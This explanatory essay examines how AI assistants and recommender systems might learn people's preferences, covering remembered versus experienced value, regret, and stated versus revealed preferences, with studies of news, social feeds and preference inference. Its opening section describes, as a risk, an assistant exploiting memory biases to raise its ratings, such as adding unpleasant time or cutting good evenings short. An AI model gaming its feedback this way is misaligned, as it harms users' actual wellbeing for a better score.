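In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, participants held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree, which still hurt, but less. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, about two-thirds picked the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

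An assistant trained on people's judgments the next morning could learn to exploit this. Suppose Ruth spends two hours on her tax return and rates every moment −3, on a scale where zero is neutral. Her total is −6, and she remembers the evening as a −3. If the assistant adds half an hour of sorting receipts, at −1, the total falls to −6.5. But her memory of the evening improves to (−3 − 1)/2 = −2, which raises the assistant's score.

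An assistant guided by remembered value could also cut good evenings short. Suppose someone spends an hour on a call they rate 5, and remembers it as a 5. If they then watch an hour of a series they rate 4, the evening's total value rises from 5 to 9, but its remembered value drops to 4.5. Training can readily pick up on endings. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say goodbye because users gave hearts at the end of a chat.

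Some people would defend the remembered score because Ruth feels the extra half hour once but may think back on the evening many times. That argument is fair for a wedding or a holiday but weaker for a Monday she'll have forgotten by Friday. The calculation above shows a risk more than a prediction, because the rule comes largely from short experiences of one kind, and an evening of dinner, a call and some television has no single obvious ending.

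### Whom to ask, about what, and after how long

Developers could collect regrets from older people, who know how their choices turned out, but those regrets come from other lives and may suit some users badly. Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009) reports that Keinan expects exceptions at both extremes: some overachievers who can no longer enjoy leisure, and some people who live so hedonistically that they have no responsible decisions to regret. Advice to relax more would help neither group. Ruth's own judgments are safer evidence about her, though she can't yet know how she'll judge her choices at sixty.

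The assistant should also pick the evenings it asks about, preferably at random, because Ruth would tend to pick the ones that stand out. It could ask which of two evenings she is happier with, because ratings of regret can bunch at the top of the scale. In the debt study, 82 percent of regrets received the highest possible score.

How the assistant words the question matters too. *What You See Is What You Regret* found that highlighting some of the available options increased people's regret, both about what they had done and about what they hadn't. If the assistant asks "Do you wish you'd called your friend?", it may create some of the regret it records. Asking how she now feels about Monday is less leading. Asking why she feels that way would help the assistant tell whether any regret comes from guilt, from a bad result or, if the assistant had suggested how to spend the evening, from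 annoyance at having listened to it.

The hardest choice is when to ask people whether they regret how they spent their time. Developers could ask about the same evenings after a day, a month and a year, which would show whether a person's regrets reverse. Existing studies can't show this. If regrets do reverse, any method that trains an assistant on these judgments needs a rule for combining them.

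Suppose that a developer gives late verdicts a weight of w and early ones a weight of 1 − w. Among the travellers and park visitors, regret at choosing work minus regret at choosing pleasure was −0.2 for last week and 2.0 for the distant past. The combined score is

−0.2(1 − w) + 2.0w

which is above zero, and so favours pleasure, once w exceeds about 0.09. In the later study of students, the differences were −1.4 and 0.3, and w would have to exceed about 0.82. With equal weights, an assistant trained on the first group would send Ruth to the party, and one trained on the second would keep her at her desk.

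## What happens when recommendations follow ideals instead of behaviour?

An assistant can ask Ruth on Sunday what she would ideally do and recommend that, rather than wait years for her regrets to settle. Researchers can test this approach by building two recommenders, one for what people feel like doing and one for what they would ideally do, and comparing how their users fare. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of this kind, using news articles rather than ways to spend an evening.

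### Two questions about each article

The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each post, they asked "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?", with answers on a 100-point scale. People also rated how likely they were to read the article now and to save it for later.

The researchers drew recommendations from ten of the articles. For each of the ten, they trained two random forests, the kind of model that Folk and colleagues used to recognise good days. One predicted a person's "actually" rating and the other predicted her "ideally" rating. Both used only her read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42 articles. The predictions were rough, off by about 25 points on average. Still, the article with the highest predicted rating was among the person's own top three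 at least 55 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a random pick.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 articles, and each then received one recommendation from the ten. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get the article they would "actually" most want to read, the one they would "ideally" most want to read, or a random one. These participants never saw the "actually" and "ideally" questions.

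The two models often picked the same article for a person, so the main comparison, which the researchers had planned in advance, covers only the 2,504 people for whom the picks differed. In this group, the model for ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the model for actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

### What people chose and what they valued

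Apart from the payment and the choice of article, the figures below are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Picked for actual preference | Picked for ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| *Before reading* | | |
| Recommendation is helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Recommendation would make me better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Company has my best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
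| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| *After reading* | | |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Feel better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People more often chose the article picked for their actual preferences, and they enjoyed it more. But they felt better off and thought their time was better spent after reading the one picked for their ideals. Both recommendations beat a random article on every measure, so even a system that learns only what people feel like reading does them some good.

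An assistant's advice helps only if people take it, so the lower take-up of ideal picks could cancel their benefits. Suppose that someone who turns down a recommendation does something else instead, which leaves her feeling better off by r on the same scale. Her average rating would be

0.40 × 3.91 + 0.60r with ideal picks

0.52 × 3.20 + 0.48r with actual picks

The ideal picks come out ahead whenever r, her rating of the alternative, is above 0.83, which is always true on a scale that starts at 1. For time well spent, they come out ahead if r is above about 2.6. For enjoyment, they come out ahead only if r is above about 5.7, which is higher than either article's average. If the ratings mean what they appear to mean, the ideal picks are better despite their lower take-up for anyone who cares more about being better off than about having fun.

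### What one article can show

Khambatta and colleagues told people that they had to read something, and gave them a choice between the recommended article and a random one from the pool. The 52 and 40 percent are the shares who chose the recommended article, so 60 percent of those who got an ideal pick preferred an unknown article. These choices differ from ordinary clicks because nobody could close the page and do something else, as Ruth can when her assistant suggests Spanish.

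Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. This kept the comparison fair, because otherwise only the keenest people would have read the ideal picks. It also meant many ratings came from people who would never have opened the article on their own, but the effects were about the same among those who had chosen the article and those who hadn't.

Another limitation is that the experiment measured "actual" preferences by asking people about them, and the models predicted those preferences from ratings, which people also reported themselves. Ruth's log would show the nights when she meant to watch one episode and watched three, but she might not mention those nights if asked what she actually wants. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of stated preference. A recommender trained on clicks and time spent might have done worse than the "actual" model, or better,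 since behaviour also contains information that people can't put into a rating.

The choice of articles favoured a clear result too. The researchers picked the ten partly because they produced large gaps between the two ratings. In the training data, the ideal pick scored about 14.8 points higher than the actual pick on the "ideally" question, but only 4.4 points lower on the "actually" question. People gave up little of what they felt like reading to get much more of what they thought they should read. If a developer gave ideal answers a weight of w and actual answers 1 − w, the ideal pick would win whenever

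14.8w > 4.4(1 − w)

which means any w above about 0.23. An hour of verbs at eight in the evening probably costs Ruth more than a two-minute article on saving for retirement, so these numbers can't tell her assistant how much weight to give her Sunday wishes.

The extra 35 cents a month is the weakest of the results for companies, because people only said what they would pay and never had to pay it. Almost half the people in a pilot study said they would pay nothing, and the researchers capped the rest of the answers at $15 so that a few large ones wouldn't dominate.

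### Does "better off" just repeat the ideal?

People may say they would ideally read about personal finance because it sounds good for them, and for the same reason they may later say that reading about it left them better off. Their rating would then reflect the kind of article more than its effect on them.

Some of the results fit this suspicion. Before anyone had read the recommended article, the ideal picks led by 0.69 points on whether the recommendation would make people better off. Reading the articles lowered both groups' ratings slightly but left the lead almost unchanged, at 0.71. People may be able to judge an article very accurately from a post about it, but it is at least as likely that they had already made up their minds.

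The ideal picks also led by less on questions further from the idea of self-improvement. Their lead was 0.39 points for time well spent and 0.18 for using the service again.

In the experiment's favour, these people had not answered the "ideally" question themselves, so they weren't just trying to be consistent with an earlier answer. Their ratings probably didn't all reflect how respectable an article sounded either, because they said they enjoyed the respectable ones less.

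A better test would use an outcome that doesn't depend on how worthy an article sounds. The researchers could have asked people a month later whether they remembered the article or had acted on it, or let them choose between the two recommenders again after using both for a week. The experiment shows that people approve more of recommendations that match their ideals, at least for the few minutes after reading a recommended article. That approval has some value, since most people would rather use a service they approve of, but it doesn't show that their lives went better.

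### What people say about the feeds they have

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a feed that learned from behaviour. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all their tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

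The algorithm learned from engagement, but its picks still matched people's stated wishes slightly better than the plain chronological list did, by 0.06 standard deviations. Its political tweets scored worse than the political tweets in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations, and were much angrier. So behaviour was a fair guide to what people said they wanted from most of their feed, except where anger kept them reading.

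The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking each person's twenty or so tweets and keeping the ten they had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side, and it contained about as much hostility towards that side as Twitter's own feed. People's stated preferences evidently have biases too. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, the simulation couldn't show whether people would have welcomed politer tweets from their opponents. Nobody used the simulated feed, so there is no evidence about how people would have felt after a week of it.

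The survey is also limited because it covered what people wanted to see when they used Twitter, but not whether they wanted to spend their time there. Ruth could approve of every tweet in her feed and still wish she had spent the hour on the phone to her friend.

A newer audit found a larger mismatch. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about general values such as tradition, caring and personal achievement, then used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted from those accounts were slightly negatively correlated with people's own (−0.15).

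How well people's behaviour reflects their values seems to depend heavily on the kind of behaviour. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied to hardly did, and among Democrats ran slightly against their values, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this weighting leads the algorithm to promote posts people object to. They haven't tested that explanation, and their data on individual behaviour come from only 961 actions by 149 people.

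If they are right, developers who learn from behaviour could do better by choosing which behaviour to learn from. An assistant might give more weight to Ruth opening her Spanish course unprompted after a week away than to her letting a third episode autoplay.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) worked with 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable sources. The participants put together a feed based on values such as accuracy and diversity, and found it more satisfying than one designed to maximize engagement. However, they were arranging it for an invented person, so they never had to scroll through it themselves. The researchers also excluded people whose behaviour already matched what they said they wanted.

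### Ten days with a feed people asked for

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) changed people's real feeds. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, an endless feed of short videos. Users tell it what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid, and it inserts wanted videos and hides unwanted ones. It also plays and likes suitable videos in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm counts them as the user's own preferences. Occasionally, it asks whether a video fits what the user had in mind, or suggests a preference to add.

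Fifteen people took part for ten days. Eight used Compass, and seven used a simpler version in which they had to visit a separate page to update their preferences or realign the feed. Compass users spent 58.7 percent of their viewing time on videos they had said they wanted, compared with 21.0 percent in the other group. They also felt more in control of their feeds and gave higher ratings for time well spent, but the difference in time well spent wasn't statistically significant. With so few people, only a very large difference would have been.

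Both systems acted on stated preferences, so the comparison doesn't show whether those preferences are a better guide than behaviour. It does show how little people do with a settings page. The seven people with the simpler version made one revision to their preferences in total, while the eight Compass users made 92. One person in the simpler group forgot that the system was there. If an assistant asks Ruth about her ideals only when she signs up, her answer will probably be outdated within weeks.

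Many of the 154 preferences people gave were for entertainment such as comedy, football or video games, and one was for clips of *Malcolm in the Middle*. People mostly named topics and seldom mentioned habits such as compulsive scrolling. The study couldn't have detected a change in those habits anyway, because the researchers asked people to watch for up to five 30-minute sessions. Outside a study, someone whose feed improves might well watch more of it, which would leave less time for everything else even if the videos were excellent.

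Steering an algorithm that keeps learning from behaviour also carries a risk. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for the public good. The platform's recommender learned from how people responded, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. Ruth's assistant could have the same problem if it recommended Spanish because of her ideals but continued to train on whatever kept her using the app.

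### Longer trials

Ten days is long for a study of this kind. According to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), hardly any published work has followed how people experience a recommender over time. Platforms have run longer experiments, but these mostly measure how much people use the product.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts, most of them from technology companies, had learned from such experiments. The experts agreed that a change that looks good in the short run rarely proves bad in the long run. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data.

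Content quality is one of the few exceptions. When YouTube showed people fewer videos that it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook sent some users only the notifications most relevant to them, and they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. In another experiment, Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

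These cases suggest that companies can lose users by chasing clicks, so a company's interests and its users' ideals may conflict less over a year than over a week. But each of these experiments counted activity as success, and a user who wanted to spend less time on YouTube would be unlikely to welcome the later rise in watch time.

In the largest independent trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative feeds with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Participants got either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives that promoted more constructive posts. The alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties but had no detectable effect on well-being. People who got them reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.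 Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, and time on X rose by about a third of a minute.

One of the alternatives added news from reliable and politically varied sources, similar to what Kim's participants chose for their ideal feeds. The people who got it reported slightly worse experiences than the control group, by 0.068 standard deviations. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual posts on their phones. More importantly, the researchers decided what counted as constructive without asking each user. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against giving people what is supposed to be good for them than against giving them what they asked for. No published trial seems to have given people what they asked for over several months and then checked whether they were glad of it.

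Some platforms ask users directly, though usually about single posts. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already use predictions of people's survey answers in ranking. The experts also agreed that doing so can make users more likely to stay, but engagement still counts for most of the ranking.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that learns from users' answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5 percent of views, and users answer it less than 2 percent of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. To keep billions of clicks from outweighing these answers, the engineers used the answers to train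 a separate part of the model. Satisfaction rose in large tests on live users, and Kuaishou has since put the system into regular use.

Li and colleagues base the question on experienced utility, and it measures something close to that because it appears while the video is still playing. It can't show whether someone who found forty videos satisfying is glad to have watched all forty. The engineers also checked the answers by confirming that satisfied people watched and liked more than usual. This gives some reassurance that the answers weren't careless, but a survey is most useful for correcting engagement data when the two disagree.

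### Can people tell which algorithm serves them?

Khambatta and colleagues suggest giving users more control over what their algorithms optimise for. That would help only if people can recognise which algorithm serves them better. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested whether they can, using real money and a task in which he could calculate the right answer.

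He first measured how 284 people felt about risk to estimate how much any lottery was worth to each of them. They then repeatedly chose one lottery from a ranked list of ten, with prizes of $0, $5 or $10. For ten rounds, an algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the person. For another ten, a different algorithm also considered what each lottery would cost a platform, and favoured lotteries the person would like but that paid out little on average. Participants knew the algorithms only as Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2. When the algorithm considered the platform's costs, they picked lotteries worth $0.57 less to them per round.

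Everyone then received a dollar to keep or spend on better odds of getting their preferred algorithm for ten more rounds. An even chance was free, and each extra percentage point cost two cents. On average, people spent 14 cents more on the algorithm that served them than on the platform's. The amount people had gained from the better algorithm explained almost none of the variation in what they paid.

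Schleef concludes that people don't reliably recognise or price an algorithm that serves their interests. The payments are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because nobody could expect to profit by paying. Paying a full dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50 to 100 percent, which was worthwhile only if the algorithms differed in value by more than $2. They never did, so even someone who understood both algorithms perfectly would have kept the dollar.

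The better algorithm always put the lottery with the highest estimated value for that person at the top, but people chose it only 45 percent of the time. They also spent about 18 seconds on each choice with either algorithm, so they hadn't learned to trust the better one. Ruth would find it even harder to compare two assistants, because she wouldn't be shown the odds for an evening as people were for the lotteries.

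## Should an assistant watch what people do or ask what they want?

If people can't reliably tell which algorithm serves them, developers can't count on Ruth to pick the right assistant. They have to decide whether they can learn more about what she wants from her log or from her answers. The log is far larger, and she can't make it flattering the way she can her answers. But her answers can include wishes she has never acted on.

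### How more minutes can mean less value

Suppose a party guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will move it out of reach. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to explain how a company that only wants to please its users can still make them worse off. The paper adds that refilling a salad bowl would be fine, so the host needs to know which kind of food the guest is eating.

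In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two selves share control of a person who is watching one item after another. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if that item appeals to it, the person goes on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to keep watching. The model counts only the reflective self's gains as the person's own, which is a moral assumption as well as a psychological one.

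The model has four quantities. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p. For someone who uses the service at all, this gives

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

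The first term in each line covers the items the person wants. The second covers the items she watches after she has had enough, gaining nothing and losing W on each.

Say Ruth watches five-minute clips worth 2 each, and could otherwise do something worth 1 in the same time. If q is 0.75, she wants four clips on average. The table shows what happens as the clips get better at hooking her but don't otherwise change.

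| Chance that a clip hooks her (p) | Minutes watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 35 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures only minutes would see steady improvement down to the fourth row, where Ruth gains nothing from watching. After that, she stops opening the app because she expects it to leave her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users.

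Long sessions aren't always a bad sign. If the clips never hooked Ruth but were varied enough that she wanted seven of them, she would also watch for 35 minutes, and her net value would be 7 instead of 1. The company couldn't use the average session length to tell these cases apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, the content that maximizes time can differ from the content that maximizes value for only two reasons. The time-maximizing content either tempts people more to keep going, or holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have done. An assistant that spread a five-minute grammar explanation over twenty messages would waste Ruth's time in the second way, without tempting her.

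The model optimistically assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts how long she will be stuck, and so avoids anything that would leave her worse off. Participants in the phone-limits experiment underestimated their temptation, so real people may keep opening an app well past the point where they would quit in the model.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways a company could gather more evidence. It could insert breaks and see whether people leave, since someone who still wants to watch will carry on. It could turn on autoplay and compare how much more time people spend on celebrity gossip and on science videos. It could also survey people after sessions of different lengths, or check whether fewer people come back as sessions get longer. But they point out that a designer needs some idea of how a break or autoplay affects people to begin with, because the data alone can't provide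 it.

### Working backwards from imperfect choices

A more ambitious approach is to design the program that interprets people's behaviour to account for their weaknesses. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation and false belief.

They model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, then $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today, so a person prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Someone who sincerely plans to start studying Spanish tomorrow, then puts it off again every evening, is changing her mind in the same way.

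People also differ in whether they expect to give in to temptation. In the paper's example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up there instead. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she didn't expect to give in. Beth has similar tastes, but she is what they call sophisticated: she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. Someone who simply liked donuts best would have little reason to take that detour.

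The program considers many possible people, each with particular wants, beliefs and degree of impatience, and works out how likely each would be to act as the observed person did. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

To see how this can overrule a simple count, suppose that an assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that Ruth prefers the series and that she prefers Spanish but is easily tempted. It watches her for three evenings. She spends two on the series, and on the third she leaves her tablet at work and studies. Say that someone who prefers the series would watch it on a given night with probability 0.8, and would leave the tablet behind to study with probability 0.02. For someone who prefers Spanish but is tempted, the figures are 0.5 and 0.2. The likelihoods are then

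prefers the series: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0128

prefers Spanish: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

This makes it about 80 percent likely that Ruth prefers Spanish, although she chose the series twice as often.

Evans and colleagues found a similar result with three trips around their imaginary town. The traveller ended up at the donut shop twice and took the detour to the café once. Their program estimated a 0.59 probability that the traveller preferred the café, while a version that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as random error. Of 50 people shown the trips, 54 percent thought the traveller preferred the café. This agrees with the program's result, but it is weak support because random guessing would produce a similar percentage.

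False beliefs can explain a choice just as well. If Beth doesn't know the noodle shop is closed, her long walk may show that she wanted noodles. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such trips without any background, they cited false beliefs or plain preferences more often than temptation. Similarly, the only reason Ruth doesn't call may be that she assumes her friend is busy.

A person may also still be finding out what suits her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer someone's goals while she is still learning to pursue them. It proves that some methods work when her choices improve in certain ways, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. Ruth's first month of Spanish evenings is therefore poor evidence of whether she wants to learn the language, because she may be using a course that doesn't suit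 her.

### One evening, two opposite readings

The 80 percent figure depended on made-up probabilities, such as the 0.02 chance that someone who prefers the series would leave her tablet at work. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a program can't learn those numbers from behaviour alone, however much behaviour it observes.

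They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action to her, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, where

p(R) = π

Many different combinations of preferences (R) and ways of acting on them (p) produce the same behavior (π). Suppose Ruth spends an evening watching the series when she could have studied Spanish.

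| What Ruth wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Series +1, Spanish −1 | Picks the option she values most | Watches the series |
| Series −1, Spanish +1 | Picks the option she values least | Watches the series |
| Series 0, Spanish 0 | Watches the series whatever its value | Watches the series |

In the first row, Ruth loves the series and chooses what she wants. In the second, she hates it and always chooses the opposite of what she wants. Watching her for more evenings wouldn't show which is true, because reversing both her wants and her way of choosing always leaves her behaviour unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and even then the observer can't tell from behaviour alone what the person wants.

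A preference for simpler explanations does little to rule out the second row, however absurd that row seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that standard, the reversed reading is hardly more complicated than the original, since it only adds two minus signs. The simplest explanations include ones like the third row, which contain almost no information about the person.

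A good friend would give a much longer explanation. Ruth likes the series, wants Spanish more, is weak when she is tired, and is wrong about her friend's evenings. A full version would have to include how strong each tendency is and when it operates. A preference for simplicity therefore counts against the explanation most likely to be true. This last step is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation.

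An observer breaks the tie with assumptions about people that don't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a mistake. People make them all the time, which is why Ruth's sister would never suppose that Ruth hates everything she does. A developer might assume that people seldom do the opposite of what they want, and that they choose worse when they are tired or facing temptation. The first assumption rules out the second row of the table. The other lets the developer treat Ruth's plans on a calm Sunday as evidence of what she wants on Monday.

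Asking Ruth has the same problem, because her answer is also behavior that has to be interpreted. If she says "I want to learn Spanish," she could be sincere, or she could be someone who always states the opposite of what she wants. But it's easier to assume that people mostly mean what they say than to accept a detailed theory of how they err at eight in the evening.

Even with reasonable assumptions, some data are much more useful than others. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) considers people who must finish a task by a deadline. Even with perfect records of when they finish, a researcher can't infer anything about their taste for immediate gratification without further assumptions about the costs of the task. If Ruth does her Spanish homework on the last possible night, she may have procrastinated or sensibly waited for a free evening. Willingness to pay for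 limits on oneself, as in the phone experiment, is clearer evidence of temptation. Leaving the tablet at work is similar evidence, because it means giving up some convenience to limit oneself.

Economists have also tried to detect temptation in ordinary choices using circumstances that change an action's later consequences but not how it feels now, such as the date of a Spanish exam. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) shows that this usually works in principle but gives imprecise estimates, because such circumstances don't capture preference reversals well, and those reversals define the problem. To observe a reversal, a researcher needs the same person's choice both before and during the temptation.

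### How answers go wrong

The case against asking is that people may not know what drives their own choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handled email at work saw pairs of invented emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The 16 emails covered every combination of four factors: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from a more or less important sender, and a routine or new request. Each person made 15 comparisons, then ranked the four factors by importance.

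People ranked urgency first on average, at 2.06, but it had almost no correlation with which emails they chose. The effort of writing the reply predicted their choices best, with a correlation of 0.597. Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the 750 choices with simple rules. A rule that weighted the factors by people's rankings was right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent for equal weights and 61.3 percent for weights based on the choices.

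The warning is real but weaker than the title suggests. People ranked effort second, at 2.18, almost level with urgency. The rule based on rankings exaggerated that difference by giving urgency 40 percent of the weight and effort 30. The weights based on choices also had an advantage, because they were derived from the same choices they then predicted. Even so, they were right on only about 27 more of the 750 comparisons.

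A factor that matters can also show a correlation near zero if its effects in opposite directions cancel out. People seemed to want help with urgent routine emails more than with urgent unfamiliar ones, although with only 16 emails this could be chance. Nobody in the study received help or sent an email. Both kinds of evidence came from answers to questions, one about particular emails and the other about factors in general.

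Lai and colleagues offer two explanations for the high ranking of urgency. Urgent emails are stressful and so easy to remember, and meeting a deadline is a more respectable reason to want help than avoiding hard work. The second explanation is an example of *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The researchers didn't measure this bias, but some of their results are consistent with it. Urgency came up in 20 percent of the reasons people gave as they made each choice, but 66 percent of people mentioned it when they looked back at the end. People also often said they cared about quality and a personal touch, which didn't predict their choices. Faulty memory could explain these results just as well, so the study can't show how much people were trying to look good.

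When Ruth is asked how she wants to spend her time, studying Spanish is the respectable answer. An assistant could check how much she exaggerates by sometimes asking about things it can verify, such as how often she studied last week. If she overstates that, it should probably trust what she says about her ideals a little less too.

People may also answer too generally. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual or creative, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who prioritised a quality didn't clearly give more credit for its measurable signs in the text, such as more numbers and names for factual answers. But those signs were mostly poor stand-ins for what people noticed, and the same people did give higher ratings to models that other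 participants saw as strong on that quality.

Concrete requests were more informative. People generally rated longer answers higher, but this preference was weaker among those who had asked for shorter ones, even if they had asked in an earlier conversation. By the same reasoning, Ruth's assistant can learn much more about what to do from "one episode at most on weeknights" than from "personal growth matters to me."

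Another common fault in surveys is to ask whether people want something without mentioning what they would give up for it. Golden and Gebreselassie (2007), in *Overemployment mismatches*, used a 2001 survey in which nearly 43,000 American workers chose between fewer hours for less money, more hours for more money, and no change. About 7 percent chose fewer hours. In a 1999 survey that didn't mention money, 30 percent wanted fewer hours.

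Even when a survey mentions the lost pay, many people may still choose shorter hours. Golden and Gebreselassie cite a 2003 survey in which 52 percent said they would give up a day's pay for a day off each week. That question didn't offer more work for more money, and people tend to choose shorter hours less often when that option is available. Answers also depend on the size of the pay cut. In 1998, half of the people surveyed said they would accept a 10 percent cut for a four-day week, but only 17 percent would accept a 20 percent cut, the full pay for the missing day. Golden and Gebreselassie also suspect that 7 percent is too low, since some workers may assume that shorter hours would mean losing benefits or working faster.

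An assistant that asks Ruth whether she wants more time for Spanish should also say what she would have to give up, and it should include options she might be embarrassed to pick, such as more time for the series.

### Asking in ways that force a choice

The simplest way to include trade-offs is to ask people to divide up a fixed 24 hours. Suppose that sleep, work, meals and chores take up 21 and a half hours of Ruth's day. Asked about each activity separately, she says she would like an hour of Spanish, 45 minutes with friends, an hour of exercise, half an hour of reading and an hour of the series. That adds up to four and a quarter hours, but she has only two and a half, so she has to cut an hour and three-quarters. What she cuts first is probably what she wants least. If she cuts Spanish to ten minutes, it was less important to her than her first answer suggested.

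The budget has to include sleep. It works better if she starts from a typical day in her log and moves half an hour at a time between activities, because few people can plan a day from scratch. The assistant then learns which activities she would cut to make time for others, which it needs to know to plan an evening.

Ruth could also choose between whole evenings, such as a call followed by one episode or an hour of Spanish followed by an early night. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested something close to this with 267 people and real money. Each person made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. An agent that saw only the earlier choices matched the person's later choices 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for an agent that saw only the instructions and 65 percent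 for one that knew nothing about the person.

Just two earlier choices were as useful as the written instructions, as long as the choices weren't easy. When an AI wrote the instructions from a person's choices, the agent's score rose to 73 percent, which suggests that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. An assistant could draft a description of Ruth's preferences from her choices and ask her to correct it. It shouldn't leave her to pick the method, since people did no better than chance at telling which agent would serve them better.

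Ellis and Huang describe this as a victory for revealed preference, but their participants were making careful decisions in a survey, with nothing tempting in front of them. The survey was closer to a good way of asking people what they want than to watching what they do at eight in the evening. Ellis and Huang note that temptation or a wish to look good could make people's choices differ from their statements, and that it would then be unclear which to treat as their true preference.

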